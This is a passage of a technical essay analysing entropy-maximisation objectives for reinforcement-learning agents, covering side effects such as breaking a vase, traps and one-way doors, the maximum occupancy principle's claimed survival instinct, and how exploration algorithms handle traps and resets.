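The penalty alone can't distinguish breaking the vase from unlocking the lift either. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty called relative reachability, which is the average loss of reachability over all states, and newly reachable states don't offset the loss. Without discounting, and measured against a robot that does nothing, the penalty for breaking the vase is 100/5,100, or about 0.02. The designer would have to multiply it by about 200 to outweigh a gain of 3.91 nats. For $k$ arrangements the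 multiplier is $(1+k)\log k$, which is about 6,900 for a thousand. The penalty for unlocking the lift is identical, so any multiplier that protects the vase also keeps the lift locked. Krakovna and colleagues suggest, as a possible extension, giving each state a weight learned from human feedback, because people care about some states much more than others.

### State spaces without a limit

One expansion can lead to another, as when a robot builds tools that let it build further tools. If each expansion multiplies the number of states by $k$, then $n$ expansions raise the maximum entropy from $\log N$ to $\log N + n\log k$. A finite environment limits this growth. If the expansions never run out, entropy has no upper bound, and any policy that stops expanding is worse than one that expands once more.

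In *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018) find a similar problem with path entropy, which can grow without limit even in a finite environment. When no stationary policy is best, they look for one whose entropy reaches a level the designer chooses. A designer could also set a target for state entropy. With a target of 4.6 nats, the robot wouldn't have to break the vase, but it would still be allowed to.

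Unlimited growth in the number of states also weakens the deterrent against traps. By the rule for the bridge over the ravine, an agent with ten states would accept a 99% chance of being trapped in return for $10^{100}$ states. A hundred objects that can each lie in ten places have $10^{100}$ arrangements, so that number is plausible.

As Savas and colleagues mention, some distributions over a countably infinite set have infinite entropy. Suppose one policy draws the agent's next room from such a distribution at every step, while another enters a one-state trap in 99% of runs and draws rooms in the same way in the rest. The second policy's average per-run entropy is 1% of infinity, which is still infinity, so the two policies tie. The proof that a maximiser avoids traps therefore requires a finite $\log N$.

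Research on exploration in infinite environments can avoid the problem by making the goal finite. In *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (2023), the agent only has to discover the states it can reach from its start in at most $L$ steps on average, passing only through other such states. The paper also assumes a reset action that returns the agent to its start from anywhere. *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (2020) explains that without some such assumption the learner may get stuck. In the room with the vase, a reset would have to mend the vase, so no change would be irreversible.

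### How finely the states are divided

The figure of 5,000 states depends on a decision to count every arrangement of the shards separately. Other descriptions of the same broken vase give other results:

| What the description records after the break | Broken states | Highest per-run entropy after the break | Best behaviour over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the vase is broken | 1 | 0 | Leaves the vase alone |
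| Which of ten zones the robot is in | 10 | 2.303 | Leaves the vase alone |
| The robot's position | 100 | 4.605 | Indifferent |
| The robot's position and the arrangement of the shards | 5,000 | 8.517 | Breaks the vase |

The broken vase is a trap in the first row and a large region in the last, although the physical event is the same.

Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) makes a similar point with a bucket of water. A robot taking the fastest way through a shallow pool would kick over a bucket whose water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can undo this by refilling the bucket. If they care about the salts, undoing it is hard, and if they care about the individual molecules, it is impossible. Armstrong concludes that a measure of irreversibility has to include some human preferences.

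Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that every action changes the world at the level of particles. To define an AI with little impact, they therefore group together all worlds that agree on a long list of chosen variables, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A longer list makes their AI safer, because the AI has to leave every variable on the list roughly as it would have been without the AI. But a state-entropy agent seeks to vary whatever listed variables it can influence, so a longer list gives it more reason to interfere.

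Many robots have continuous coordinates, so the volume of a region replaces the number of states. A trap that holds the robot at a single point has zero volume, so it lowers the entropy without limit. In experiments with simulated robots, Mutti and colleagues estimate entropy from the distance between each recorded state and its $k$-th nearest neighbour. They mostly use $k = 4$, so by their formula five identical recorded states make the estimate minus infinity. An agent would therefore avoid such a trap even with a deadline, but a robot that merely stands still for five steps gets the same estimate.

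Measuring states by volume can also favor breaking the vase. If the state description has separate coordinates for every shard, those coordinates can't vary independently while the vase is whole, so the intact states together have zero volume. The exact entropy is then minus infinity for every policy that spares the vase, and finite for a policy that breaks it and spreads the shards evenly.

### A clock in the state

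If the state description is fine enough, for example because it includes a time-step counter, no state ever recurs. Every move is then irreversible, and an agent visits $T$ different states in $T$ steps, so its per-run entropy is $\log T$ whatever it does. A robot that falls into the cellar at the first step scores the same as one that tours the rooms. Discounting doesn't help, because all endless runs still get the same score, which is 5.60 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

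Pooled entropy can still tell policies apart. The share of state $s$ at time $t$ is $d_t(s)/T$, which gives

$$H_{\text{pooled}} = \log T + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} H(d_t).$$

The agent now gains when its location is hard to predict at each step. With 99 rooms and a one-state cellar, it does best if 1% of runs enter the cellar at the first step and the others never do. Entering near the end of every run was optimal without the counter, but it is now worse than never entering, because every run spends its last steps in the same state.

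A clock whose dial repeats after $C$ ticks is harmless over unlimited time if it runs everywhere, because it adds $\log C$ to the best score of both free and captured agents. The result is different if the only changing display is a television at the bottom of a pit, cycling through 1,000 pictures that count as part of the state. A robot stuck in front of it has a per-run entropy of $\log 1000 \approx 6.908$, compared with at most 2.303 in ten rooms. A robot maximizing this entropy would therefore enter the pit, even though it could do nothing there but watch the television.

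Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) note in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* that clocks, television screens and trees outside the window can make every image from a household robot's camera unique. They tested exploration methods on 16 tasks in MiniHack, a set of environments based on the dungeon game NetHack. One method, NovelD, gives the agent a bonus only for states it hasn't yet visited in the current run. The observations contained a step counter, so every state was new and NovelD performed poorly.

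A version of NovelD that counted only the agent's positions did very well on the nine navigation tasks but failed on all seven tasks that required other skills. A version that counted only the game's text messages showed the opposite pattern. These agents also received task rewards, and NovelD's bonus isn't state entropy, but both measures depend on what counts as the same state.

### Entropy measured on chosen features

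Designers can avoid the clock problem by measuring entropy on selected features of the state. Hazan and colleagues did this for Ant, a simulated walking robot whose state has 29 dimensions. They kept its two horizontal coordinates and compressed the other 27 dimensions into five random combinations. The planner saw the full state, but the estimate of the occupancy used only these seven features. (Their other two tasks, a car and a pendulum, have only two dimensions, so they needed no such reduction.)

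Even with seven features, the bins that Hazan and colleagues chose produce $16^2 \times 15^5$ cells, or about 194 million. They estimated the occupancy from 100,000 steps at a time, so the robot could visit at most 0.05% of the cells per estimate.

Mutti and colleagues also measured entropy on part of the state, using seven dimensions for Ant and 24 of 63 for a robotic hand. They did this to get reliable, interpretable behaviour, and they show that their method can handle many more dimensions.

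A loss outside the chosen features doesn't lower the agent's achievable entropy unless it limits movement within them. Suppose the entropy is computed only over the 100 positions of a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot can still reach $\log 100$ if it breaks its arm, but its long-run entropy falls to zero if it breaks a wheel and can't move. Because only position counts, rearranging the vase's shards no longer raises the entropy, so the robot has no reason to seek out the vase.

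But the objective gives the robot no reason to protect the vase either. Suppose the robot has 100 steps to visit the 100 positions, and the vase stands on the only route that visits each of them once. If walking around the vase means visiting two positions twice and missing two others, the robot's entropy is 4.577 nats, compared with 4.605 if it breaks the vase. A robot that maximizes entropy would therefore break the vase, even though the difference is only 0.028 nats.

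Adding a feature that records whether the vase is whole makes the robot's behavior worse. The robot then has 100 intact and 100 broken states. With unlimited time, it is still indifferent between breaking the vase and leaving it whole. With a deadline, it now deliberately breaks the vase halfway through the run because it can then cover 200 states instead of 100.

An agent can also learn its features. Henaff and colleagues train a network to predict which action the agent took between two successive observations. The resulting features tend to leave out things the agent can't influence, such as clocks and televisions. Their method, E3B, outperformed the others across the MiniHack tasks without hand-picked features, and *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) adopted its bonus for that reason.

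Learned features of this kind would probably do little to protect against irreversible damage. They include shards that the robot can push around, because the shards help to identify the robot's actions. A painting that the robot has ruined and can't change any further doesn't help to identify actions, so the features are likely to leave it out, even though the loss is permanent.

### Choosing features that restore caution

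One could object that these are bad descriptions, and that a designer who picks a good one gets a cautious agent. The first row of the table supports this objection, because if all broken conditions count as one state, an agent that maximises per-run entropy with unlimited time leaves the vase alone.

But to write that description, the designer has to know that the vase can break, which conditions count as broken, and that a whole vase matters more than being able to rearrange its shards. For the lift, the designer has to do the opposite and count all the newly reachable rooms separately. The transitions are the same in both environments, so the agent can't tell from them which treatment is right.

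The designer can also weight the states. Hazan and colleagues mention objectives that compare the occupancy with a chosen target distribution $Q$. If an agent minimises the relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,Q)$ within each run over unlimited time, its minimum in a freely connected region $C$ is $-\log Q(C)$, where $Q(C)$ is the region's total weight. It therefore settles in the region with the greatest total weight instead of the one with the most states. To protect the vase, each intact state needs more than 50 times the weight of a broken one. With a deadline, the robot still breaks the vase near the end unless the broken states have zero weight, which amounts to a prohibition.

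In their experiments, Hazan and colleagues used the reverse measure, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{Unif}\,\|\,d)$, which is infinite if any cell gets no visits. Taken literally, this makes staying out of a reachable trap infinitely bad.

Methods that aim directly at avoiding side effects need similar information. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes the problem as keeping a predefined safe state within reach, which requires somebody to define that state. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose a physical standard, by which a change is irreversible in proportion to the time and energy needed to undo it. Smashing a glass jar is therefore much harder to reverse than taking off its lid. This standard doesn't need a list of valuable objects, but it can't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, because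 making an omelette is as hard to undo as smashing the jar.

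## Path entropy and the claim that survival follows from it

State entropy depends on where an agent has spent its time, so an agent with a time limit can maximise it and still end the run in a trap. Path entropy looks more promising because it rewards the variety of what the agent can still do. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) base a theory of behaviour on path entropy in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that animals and robots aim to occupy as much of the space of future actions and states as possible, and that food and safety are only means to that end. They say the theory "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct", since a dead agent has no further paths to occupy.

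### What the agent maximises

At each step, the agent earns the entropy of its choice of action plus the entropy of the state that follows. Later steps count for less:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha\, H(A\mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about which action the agent picks in state $s_t$. The second is the uncertainty about the next state after the agent has picked an action. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term matters. With $\alpha = 1$, an agent that picks evenly among four actions earns $\log 4$ per step from the first term. The second term is zero if every action has only one possible result. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ in most of their experiments, so only the entropy of the actions counts.

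The logarithm follows from three conditions on the gain $C(p)$ an agent gets from taking a step of probability $p$. The gain must be larger for less likely steps, it must change smoothly with $p$, and the expected gain from a two-step path must equal the sum of the expected gains from its steps. Only $C(p) = -k\log p$, with $k$ positive, meets all three. The last condition alone implies that $C(1) = 0$, because two steps of probability 1 make a path of probability 1, so $C(1) = C(1) + C(1)$. An agent in an absorbing state with a single available action takes only steps of probability 1, so it gains nothing from then on.

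This is why averaging over runs can't conceal capture under path entropy, although it can under pooled state entropy. Both measures cover all the runs a policy can produce, but path entropy counts a difference between runs only once, at the step where it arises. Suppose $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and the door drops the agent into one of 990 pits at random. The fall yields $\log 990 \approx 6.9$ nats, and every later step yields zero. An agent moving at random among ten rooms earns $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats at every step, so without discounting it catches up after about three steps.

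### Four safe actions and one fatal one

Suppose an agent has five actions in every state. Four keep it alive with the same choices as before, and the fifth kills it, leaving one action that does nothing. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s')}$ when the action leads to a single next state $s'$. Death has value 0, so the fatal action has weight 1. The value $V$ of being alive then satisfies

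$$V = \log\big(4e^{\gamma V} + 1\big), \qquad \Pr(\text{fatal action}) = e^{-V}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.5$, this equation is quadratic in $e^{V/2}$ with the solution $2+\sqrt5$, so the agent has a 5.6% chance of taking the fatal action at each step. For larger $\gamma$, this probability is close to $4^{-1/(1-\gamma)}$.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Chance of the fatal action per step | Average life |
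|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5 steps |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 18 steps |
| 0.9 | about 1 in a million | about a million steps |
| 0.99 | about $6 \times 10^{-61}$ | about $10^{60}$ steps |

A robot that takes one step per second would survive for about twelve days at $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it would in practice never take the fatal action, although over unlimited time it is still certain to do so. The probability can't be zero, because the entropy gained per unit of probability added to an action grows without limit as that action's probability approaches zero. State entropy has the same property for rarely visited states, but with action entropy a single fatal step forfeits all later entropy, which makes that step much less likely. With 99 rooms, one cellar state and $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximiser of pooled state entropy without a clock takes the door with probability 1/9,801 per step, while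 a maximiser of action entropy takes it with probability of about $3 \times 10^{-200}$ per step.

The aversion also depends on how much choice the agent has while it is alive. Suppose it has only one safe action and one fatal action, like a robot that must follow a fixed track or fall. Staying on the track forever yields no entropy, so the agent can gain entropy only by risking death. It takes the fatal action with a probability of 16.5% per step at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 3.3% at $\gamma = 0.99$. In the second case it lives for only about 30 steps on average, although its planning timescale is 100 steps. Path entropy rewards future choices, so it discourages death only to the extent that the agent would have choices to make if it survived.

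### Agents that have to eat

In their main experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of four rooms, each with 5×5 cells and a food source in one corner. The agent could move in eight directions or stay where it was. Its energy, at most 100 units, fell by one at every step and rose when the agent visited food. Once its energy reached zero, its only available action from then on was to do nothing. The agent knew the environment completely and maximised action entropy with $\gamma = 0.99$. Runs lasted up to 50,000 steps.

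The agent entered all four rooms and, unless each meal gave very little energy, visited every cell. At low energy it went almost straight to food, since wandering would have left it with no later choices. An agent that chose its moves uniformly at random starved before exploring much of the grid.

A third agent earned a reward for each step it stayed alive, plus a tiny reward for food. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made it choose a random action 45% of the time, because at that level it still survived as long as the entropy maximiser. It stayed near one food source for most of the run. The comparison shows that an entropy maximiser covers more ground for a given lifespan, but since the third agent's lifespan depended on the amount of added randomness, it doesn't show that entropy keeps an agent alive better than a direct reward for survival.

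The same pattern appeared in a simulated cart balancing a pole, where the run ended for good if the pole tipped beyond 36 degrees or the cart hit a border. An agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly upright, while the entropy maximiser swung it from side to side and sometimes came close to the borders. A simulated four-legged robot, trained without a known model of its environment, learned to stay on its feet, walk and sometimes jump.

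*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't observe everything. The agent lives on a 5×5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. In one version, a full source has a 20% chance of becoming empty at each step, and an empty one has the same chance of refilling. The agent can see whether a source has food only when it stands there, so elsewhere it has to plan with probabilities.

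They compared the occupancy agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which agents act to reach preferred states and reduce their uncertainty. The active-inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy, and a parameter $d$ controlled how strictly it followed its best plan. At $d = 0.8$, where the two agents' lifespans were closest, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active-inference agent 3.8 times. The occupancy agent spent 26% of its time on a food source, compared with 41% for the active-inference agent.

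At $d = 10$, the active inference agent survived for 4,883 steps on average, compared with 539 at $d = 0.5$, but it barely explored, staying at a single food source 99.8% of the time. No setting of $d$ matched the occupancy agent's coverage of the grid at the same lifespan. The occupancy agent is therefore better when the purpose is exploration, but a designer who mainly wants the machine to survive would do better with active inference.

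### What a dead agent can still do

In all these environments, a dead agent has exactly one action, or the designers set its value to zero, which amounts to the same thing. A real machine may keep more. Like the robot at the bottom of a pit, a paralysed robot that picks at random among $k$ idle commands still earns $\log k$ per step, so its value is $\log k/(1-\gamma)$ instead of zero. In the example with four safe actions and one fatal one, this changes the behaviour as follows:

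| Idle commands after death | Fatal action per step, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Fatal action per step, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | $6 \times 10^{-61}$ |
| 2 | 0.05% | $4 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| 3 | 1.6% | $10^{-13}$ |
| 4 | 9.4% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 29% | 33% |

With four idle commands, a dead agent has as many options as a living one has safe actions. The living agent's only advantage is a fifth option, the fatal action, which is enough to keep it somewhat averse to dying. With five idle commands, the living agent's five actions are equally good and the aversion disappears. With six, the agent prefers the fatal action to any safe one, and a longer planning horizon strengthens this preference.

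Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a variant that measures the entropy of the agent's choices relative to an even choice among the available actions. This subtracts $\log k$ in a state with $k$ actions, so the best score is zero in every state, including death. The agent then picks evenly among its actions everywhere, and in the four rooms it died very quickly. They point out that counting the same fixed set of actions in every state, even after death, would restore the original behaviour, but they find this hard to justify because a dead agent can't take most of those actions.

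For continuous commands, the choice of units can change whether the agent does better by surviving. If a motor accepts any force between -1 and 1, a uniform distribution over that range has an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. In units ten times as large, the same forces run from -0.1 to 0.1, and the entropy is $\log 0.2 \approx -1.61$. If death counts as zero, an agent with only this motor then does best by dying as soon as it can.

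A natural fix is to count commands by their effects, so that twenty commands that all do nothing count as one. Empowerment, an older objective, does something close to this. It measures how much information an agent's actions give about the resulting states, so idle commands add nothing to it. But in the four rooms, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that an empowerment maximiser alternated between the middle of a room and a food source, and rarely went anywhere else.

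### Does death lower entropy?

Kiefer (2025) objects in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that an agent that simply wanted to maximise entropy should find death attractive. When an organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and its body moves towards thermal equilibrium, the state of highest entropy. The agent avoids death only if the theory has already divided the world into an agent with a set of actions and an environment around it. Kiefer concludes that this division is a hidden constraint, and that survival follows from the constraint together with long-term entropy maximisation.

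The best reply is that path entropy, at least with $\beta = 0$, measures the uncertainty in the agent's choices, not the entropy of matter. A decaying body makes no choices, so physical decay gives the agent no reason to seek death under this version of the objective, which Kiefer notes is the one used by default in the experiments.

The reply fails when the objective includes next-state entropy. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the dead body's condition at each step is a random draw from $K$ possibilities. Being dead earns $\log K$ per step, just as $K$ idle commands would. The living agent in the example earns at most $\log 5$ per step, so death is the better state for any $K$ above 5. A physical description of a decaying body has far more possible conditions than that. The designer can avoid this by treating all dead conditions as one state, but, as with a broken vase, the result depends on how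 finely they divide the states.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote largely accept the weaker form of Kiefer's argument. They say that the survival mechanism emerges implicitly from how terminal states are treated, which can be modeled as leaving the agent a single action. In active inference the same choice is explicit, because the designer has to set a penalty for death. When they set that penalty to zero, agents with $d$ up to about 2.5 rated a nearly starved state above a well-fed one. At a penalty of 1,382, the value consistent with the agent's stated preferences, the agents lived far longer but covered much less of the grid. The published comparison uses 100, a compromise that kept the agents alive and their behavior varied.

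The occupancy agent's value of zero for death is also an assumption. If a dead agent were counted as having five commands that do nothing, the value of death at $\gamma = 0.99$ would be 161, the same as for a living agent with five harmless actions. Kiefer is therefore right that survival doesn't follow from entropy alone, though the claim that death should attract the agent holds only for some versions of the objective. The assumption may be reasonable for an engineered robot, because its designers decide which commands to count and can count all of a dead robot's commands as one if they can tell when it is dead.

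### Deadlines

With a deadline and no discounting, maximising action entropy in a deterministic environment means making all possible action sequences equally likely. In the example with four safe actions and one fatal one, an agent with one step left has five possible sequences. With two steps left it has $4 \times 5 + 1 = 21$, since each safe action leaves five possibilities and the fatal one leaves only one. With three steps left it has 85. In each case only one sequence starts with the fatal action, so the agent takes that action with probability 1/85 with three steps left, 1/21 with two and 1/5 with one.

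Of all sequences over $T$ steps, $4^T$ avoid the fatal action, which is very nearly three quarters of the total when $T$ is large. The remaining quarter or so end in death, nearly all in the last few steps, and this fraction does not shrink as $T$ grows. With $n$ safe actions, it approaches $1/n$.

This is milder than the effect of a deadline on state entropy. With 99 rooms and a one-state cellar, a maximiser of per-run state entropy enters the cellar in every run of at least 100 steps. An action-entropy maximiser, which has 99 safe moves in each room, enters it in about 1% of runs. It gains nothing from time spent in the cellar and uses the door only as one more possible move near the deadline, when entering forfeits little future entropy. A laboratory with only one robot would still have about a 1% chance of losing it in each run.

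### One-way doors

An action-entropy maximiser values the region behind a one-way door by the number of actions available there, not the number of states. In the running example the two numbers are equal, because an agent in a region of $M$ states can choose any of them as its next state. The table shows how often an agent with 100 rooms goes through the door at $\gamma = 0.99$.

| States behind the door ($M$) | Chance of crossing per step |
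|---|---|
| 50 | $2 \times 10^{-32}$ |
| 90 | 3 in 10 million |
| 99 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.57% |
| 101 | 0.99% |
| 900 | 88% |

Per-run state entropy with unlimited time has a sharp threshold at $M = 100$, but here the change is gradual. An agent with 99 states behind the door crosses after about 360 steps on average, even though it will have slightly less choice on the other side. It crosses because the door gives it an extra option for as long as it stays on the first side.

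The two objectives lead to different behaviour when every region offers the same moves. Suppose an agent on a large grid can always step in four directions, and a fifth action takes it through a one-way door to another grid with the same four moves. If its objective counts only actions, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ it crosses with a probability of 9.4% per step, whether the new grid has a hundred cells or a million. The paralysed robot with four idle commands gives the same figure, because this objective assigns the same value to four moves across a million cells as to four commands that do nothing.

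For the same reason, the agent has no special incentive to break the vase. If it has the same commands before and after, breaking the vase doesn't change its path entropy, whereas under state entropy the robot gained 3.91 nats. But the agent doesn't protect the vase either, and since it acts as randomly as it safely can, it is likely to knock the vase over by accident.

The agent is also no more cautious about large gains. Suppose crossing the ravine would give it 100 safe actions per step instead of ten. Crossing would then be about as good as staying if the risk of a fatal fall were close to 50%, which is also the limit for per-run state entropy with unlimited time.

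### Attraction to random transitions

Setting $\beta$ above zero rewards the agent for transitions it can't predict, including harmful ones. If the earlier ten-room example also has a door that drops the agent into one of 990 pits at random, and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the random landing multiplies the door's weight by 990. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the future entropy lost in a pit still outweighs this, and the agent takes the door about once in ten million steps. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it takes the door with 73% probability at every step.

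Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues studied this attraction by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The agent spent more time in that room as $\beta$ increased, and less as $\gamma$ increased, because an agent that looks further ahead gives more weight to reaching food reliably. In the cart-pole task, they made the controls unreliable on half of the track. Agents with a higher $\beta$ spent more time there, and for some combinations of $\beta$ and noise their life expectancy fell considerably. So the term that rewards a wider variety of states can reduce the survival that the theory is supposed to produce.

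The agent is also attracted to anything else random in the state description. In another experiment, it shared a grid with a pet that moved at random, and it could open or close a fence that confined the pet. The fence was open about half the time with $\beta = 0$ and almost always with $\beta = 1$, because a free pet has more possible next positions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would do the same for an inanimate object that moved at random.

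The objective can also lead an agent to choose random transitions over useful information. Viteri and colleagues describe an environment with five states in which an agent can either read an unknown bit, which takes it to one of two states that reveal the bit's value, or choose a random transition to one of two uninformative states. All four of these states are absorbing, so the agent gains entropy only on the first step. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, reading has weight 1 and the random transition has weight 2, so the optimal agent reads the bit only one time in three, whatever its discount factor. With $\beta = 0$, it would read the bit half the time, since both actions would have equal weight and knowing the bit would still have no value to the agent.

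## Learning where the traps are, resets and the end of an episode

In the calculations so far, the agent has known where every door leads. A learning agent has to find out, and often it can only learn that a door leads to a trap by going through it. So even when the best policy never takes that door, as with per-run entropy and unlimited time, a learner may take it before finding that policy.

Suppose a learner has one endless run in an environment with 100 rooms and an unfamiliar door. The door leads either to a one-state trap or to a region of 10,000 states, and the learner can't tell which until it goes through. The probability $p$ that it ever does so is therefore the same in both environments. Compared with the best policy for each environment, it loses $4.605\,p$ nats on average if the door leads to the trap and $4.605\,(1-p)$ if it leads to the large region. For any $p$, at least one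 of these losses is 2.3 nats or more. The objective ranks the outcomes but doesn't indicate which environment the learner is in.

### How an unvisited trap gets the highest reward

In each round, the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues gives the highest rewards to the states that its collection of policies visits least, including every unvisited state. A state's reward is the rate at which entropy would rise if the state's share of visits grew slightly. A planner finds the best policy for these rewards, and the algorithm adds it to the collection with a small weight and scales down the weights of the others.

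For ordinary entropy, this rate is $-\log d(s) - 1$, which is infinite for a state with no visits. Hazan and colleagues therefore add a small constant $\sigma$ inside the logarithm, and the reward becomes

$$r(s) = -\log\big(d(s)+\sigma\big) - \frac{d(s)}{d(s)+\sigma}.$$

For 100 states and a permitted error of 0.1 nats, their guarantee sets $\sigma = 0.00005$. If the collection covers 99 rooms evenly and has never entered the one-state trap, each room gives a reward of about 3.6 per step and the trap gives about 9.9. The planner maximizes the discounted sum of rewards, so the next policy goes through the door immediately and stays in the trap forever.

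Covering the trap raises entropy by only about 0.01 nats in total, but the planner uses the rate of gain for the first tiny increase in the trap's share, and it plans as though the trap's reward would stay at 9.9 at every step. The small weights of the new policies correct for this. At the weight that the guarantee prescribes, 0.00000025 per policy, about 40,000 policies in a row would go straight into the trap before its share reached 1% and its reward fell to that of a room. At a more practical weight of 10%, one new policy would send a tenth of all runs into the trap, and diluting that to 1% would take about 22 more policies.

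The contrast is sharper with the relative entropy that Hazan and colleagues used in their experiments, because it rewards states in proportion to $1/d(s)$. With the same constant added to each share, the reward per step would be about 200 in the trap and about 1 in a room.

It also matters how the agent uses the finished collection. In theory it draws one policy at the start of each run, so about 1% of runs end in the trap. When Mutti and colleagues compared their own method with this one, they followed its original implementation, which draws a new policy from the collection at every step. In the running example, an agent that does this has a 1% chance of taking the door at each step. It falls in after about 100 steps on average, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the trap gets about half of the discounted time instead of 1%. (Their tasks had no such trap, and they report that drawing one policy per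 run gave worse results.)

If the environment is known, the captures during planning are only simulated. For an unknown environment, Hazan and colleagues assume that the agent can act for a number of steps and then reset. The agent counts a state as known once it has tried every action there at least $m$ times. The planner treats all other states as absorbing and gives them the highest possible reward, and when the agent reaches one, it picks the action it has tried least. This is a standard way to make a learner explore, and it works well if every mistake ends with a reset.

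In the running example, each of the 99 rooms has its own door, and the agent has to try each door $m$ times. With $m = 10$, it enters the trap at least 990 times before it has learned the rooms. (The guarantee uses an $m$ above $10^{14}$ for a planning error of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, but this is a worst-case bound.) Without resets, the agent stays in the trap the first time it enters, so the algorithm never gets the data it needs to learn that 1% was the right share.

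### Rewards based on distance

With continuous states, many methods estimate entropy from the distances between recorded states, including MEPOL (Mutti and colleagues, 2021). MEPOL collects a batch of runs, estimates the entropy of all the states in them, and adjusts the policy to raise the estimate. It limits each round of adjustments so that the state distribution doesn't change too much before it collects new runs.

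In $p$ dimensions, a state's contribution to the entropy estimate is $p$ times the logarithm of the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, apart from constants. In two dimensions, a state for which this distance is 100 times the typical value therefore contributes 9.2 more than a typical state. The first recorded visit to a distant pit scores very well, but if the robot then lies still at the bottom, the identical states make the estimate collapse.

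MEPOL would therefore treat the two kinds of pit differently. It has no bonus for states that no run has reached, so the agent first falls in by chance. If the pit holds the robot at a single point, the entropy estimate is low and the agent learns to stay out. If the robot can drive around the pit floor, the states recorded there are spread out and far from all the others, so the estimate rises and the agent learns to go there more often. In both cases, the learning depends on further runs that start outside the pit.

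Later methods turn the distance into a reward for each step. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ELEMENT*, describe the reward of one such method, Active Pre-Training (APT), as

$$r(s) = \log\big(1 + \text{distance from } s \text{ to its nearest neighbours}\big).$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward depends only on the distance to the single nearest neighbour. If familiar states lie 0.1 units from their neighbours and a pit lies 10 units from anything the agent has seen, the agent receives a reward of 0.095 for visiting a familiar state and 2.4 for its first visit to the pit. It receives no reward for each further step in the pit, because the nearest recorded state is then the pit itself.

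At $\gamma = 0.99$, a lifetime of familiar states gives a total discounted reward of about 9.5, so an agent that could predict these rewards would stay out of the pit. But as the memory fills up, the familiar states end up only 0.01 units apart. Each then gives a reward of about 0.01, and a lifetime of them totals 1.0, less than the single reward of 2.4 for entering the pit. The incentive to enter the pit therefore grows as the other states become more familiar. Li and colleagues describe the same decline in rewards, though their concern is that it discourages the agent from using familiar routes to reach new places.

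ELEMENT addresses this problem by adding a second reward based on single episodes. A state gets a high reward if the episodes that contain it have high entropy on average. This would help with traps that the agent has already entered. If the agent falls into a one-state trap after 100 of 1,000 steps, the entropy of that episode is at most 0.785, compared with 4.595 for an even tour of 99 rooms, so the trap gets a low episodic reward. A trap that the agent has never entered appears in no episode, so the data contain no evidence against it. If the agent learns to fall in just before the end of an episode, the episodes containing the trap have an entropy of up to 4.605, and the episodic reward for the trap becomes as high as for any room.

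So distance-based methods can learn some caution about point-like traps, but the agent has to be caught at least once in each trap that doesn't resemble an earlier one. That may be acceptable in a simulator.

### Resets make a trap reversible

A reset changes the environment that the agent learns about. If the agent is returned to a random room one step after it falls into the trap, the trap is an ordinary state that it can leave. With 99 rooms and no discounting, visiting all 100 states equally often requires the agent to enter the trap with probability 1/99 on each step it takes from a room. The agent has correctly learned that falling in loses it only one step. If a laboratory then copies this policy to a robot that nobody resets, the robot falls into the trap after about 99 steps on average and stays there.

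The cliff in the grid experiments of Adamczyk and colleagues resets the agent in this way. The agent learns to steer away from the cliff because every fall returns it to cells it has already visited often, although the behavior looks like caution. On a 20-cell path along the edge, for example, one of the four directions at each cell would lead over the cliff. An agent choosing directions at random would have a 0.3% chance of taking 20 steps without falling, so it would rarely see the far end.

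How strongly the agent avoids such a cliff therefore depends on where the reset puts it. If falling took it to a rarely visited part of the grid, the objective would reward jumping. The objective in these experiments also counts pairs of states and actions, so the best policy still steps off the edge now and then to cover that action. If the agent could not leave the bottom of the cliff, those occasional steps would be enough to make it certain that the agent eventually gets trapped.

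Resets at fixed times have a weaker effect. A captured agent stays in the trap until the end of the run, so only an early capture hurts the objective. The agent learns the policy for a finite horizon, which includes stepping into the trap just before the end.

### Ending the episode at capture

Many simulators stop an episode when the robot falls or crashes, and the agent collects no further reward. This can lead the agent to avoid or seek falls and crashes, depending on whether the rewards it would otherwise have collected are positive or negative.

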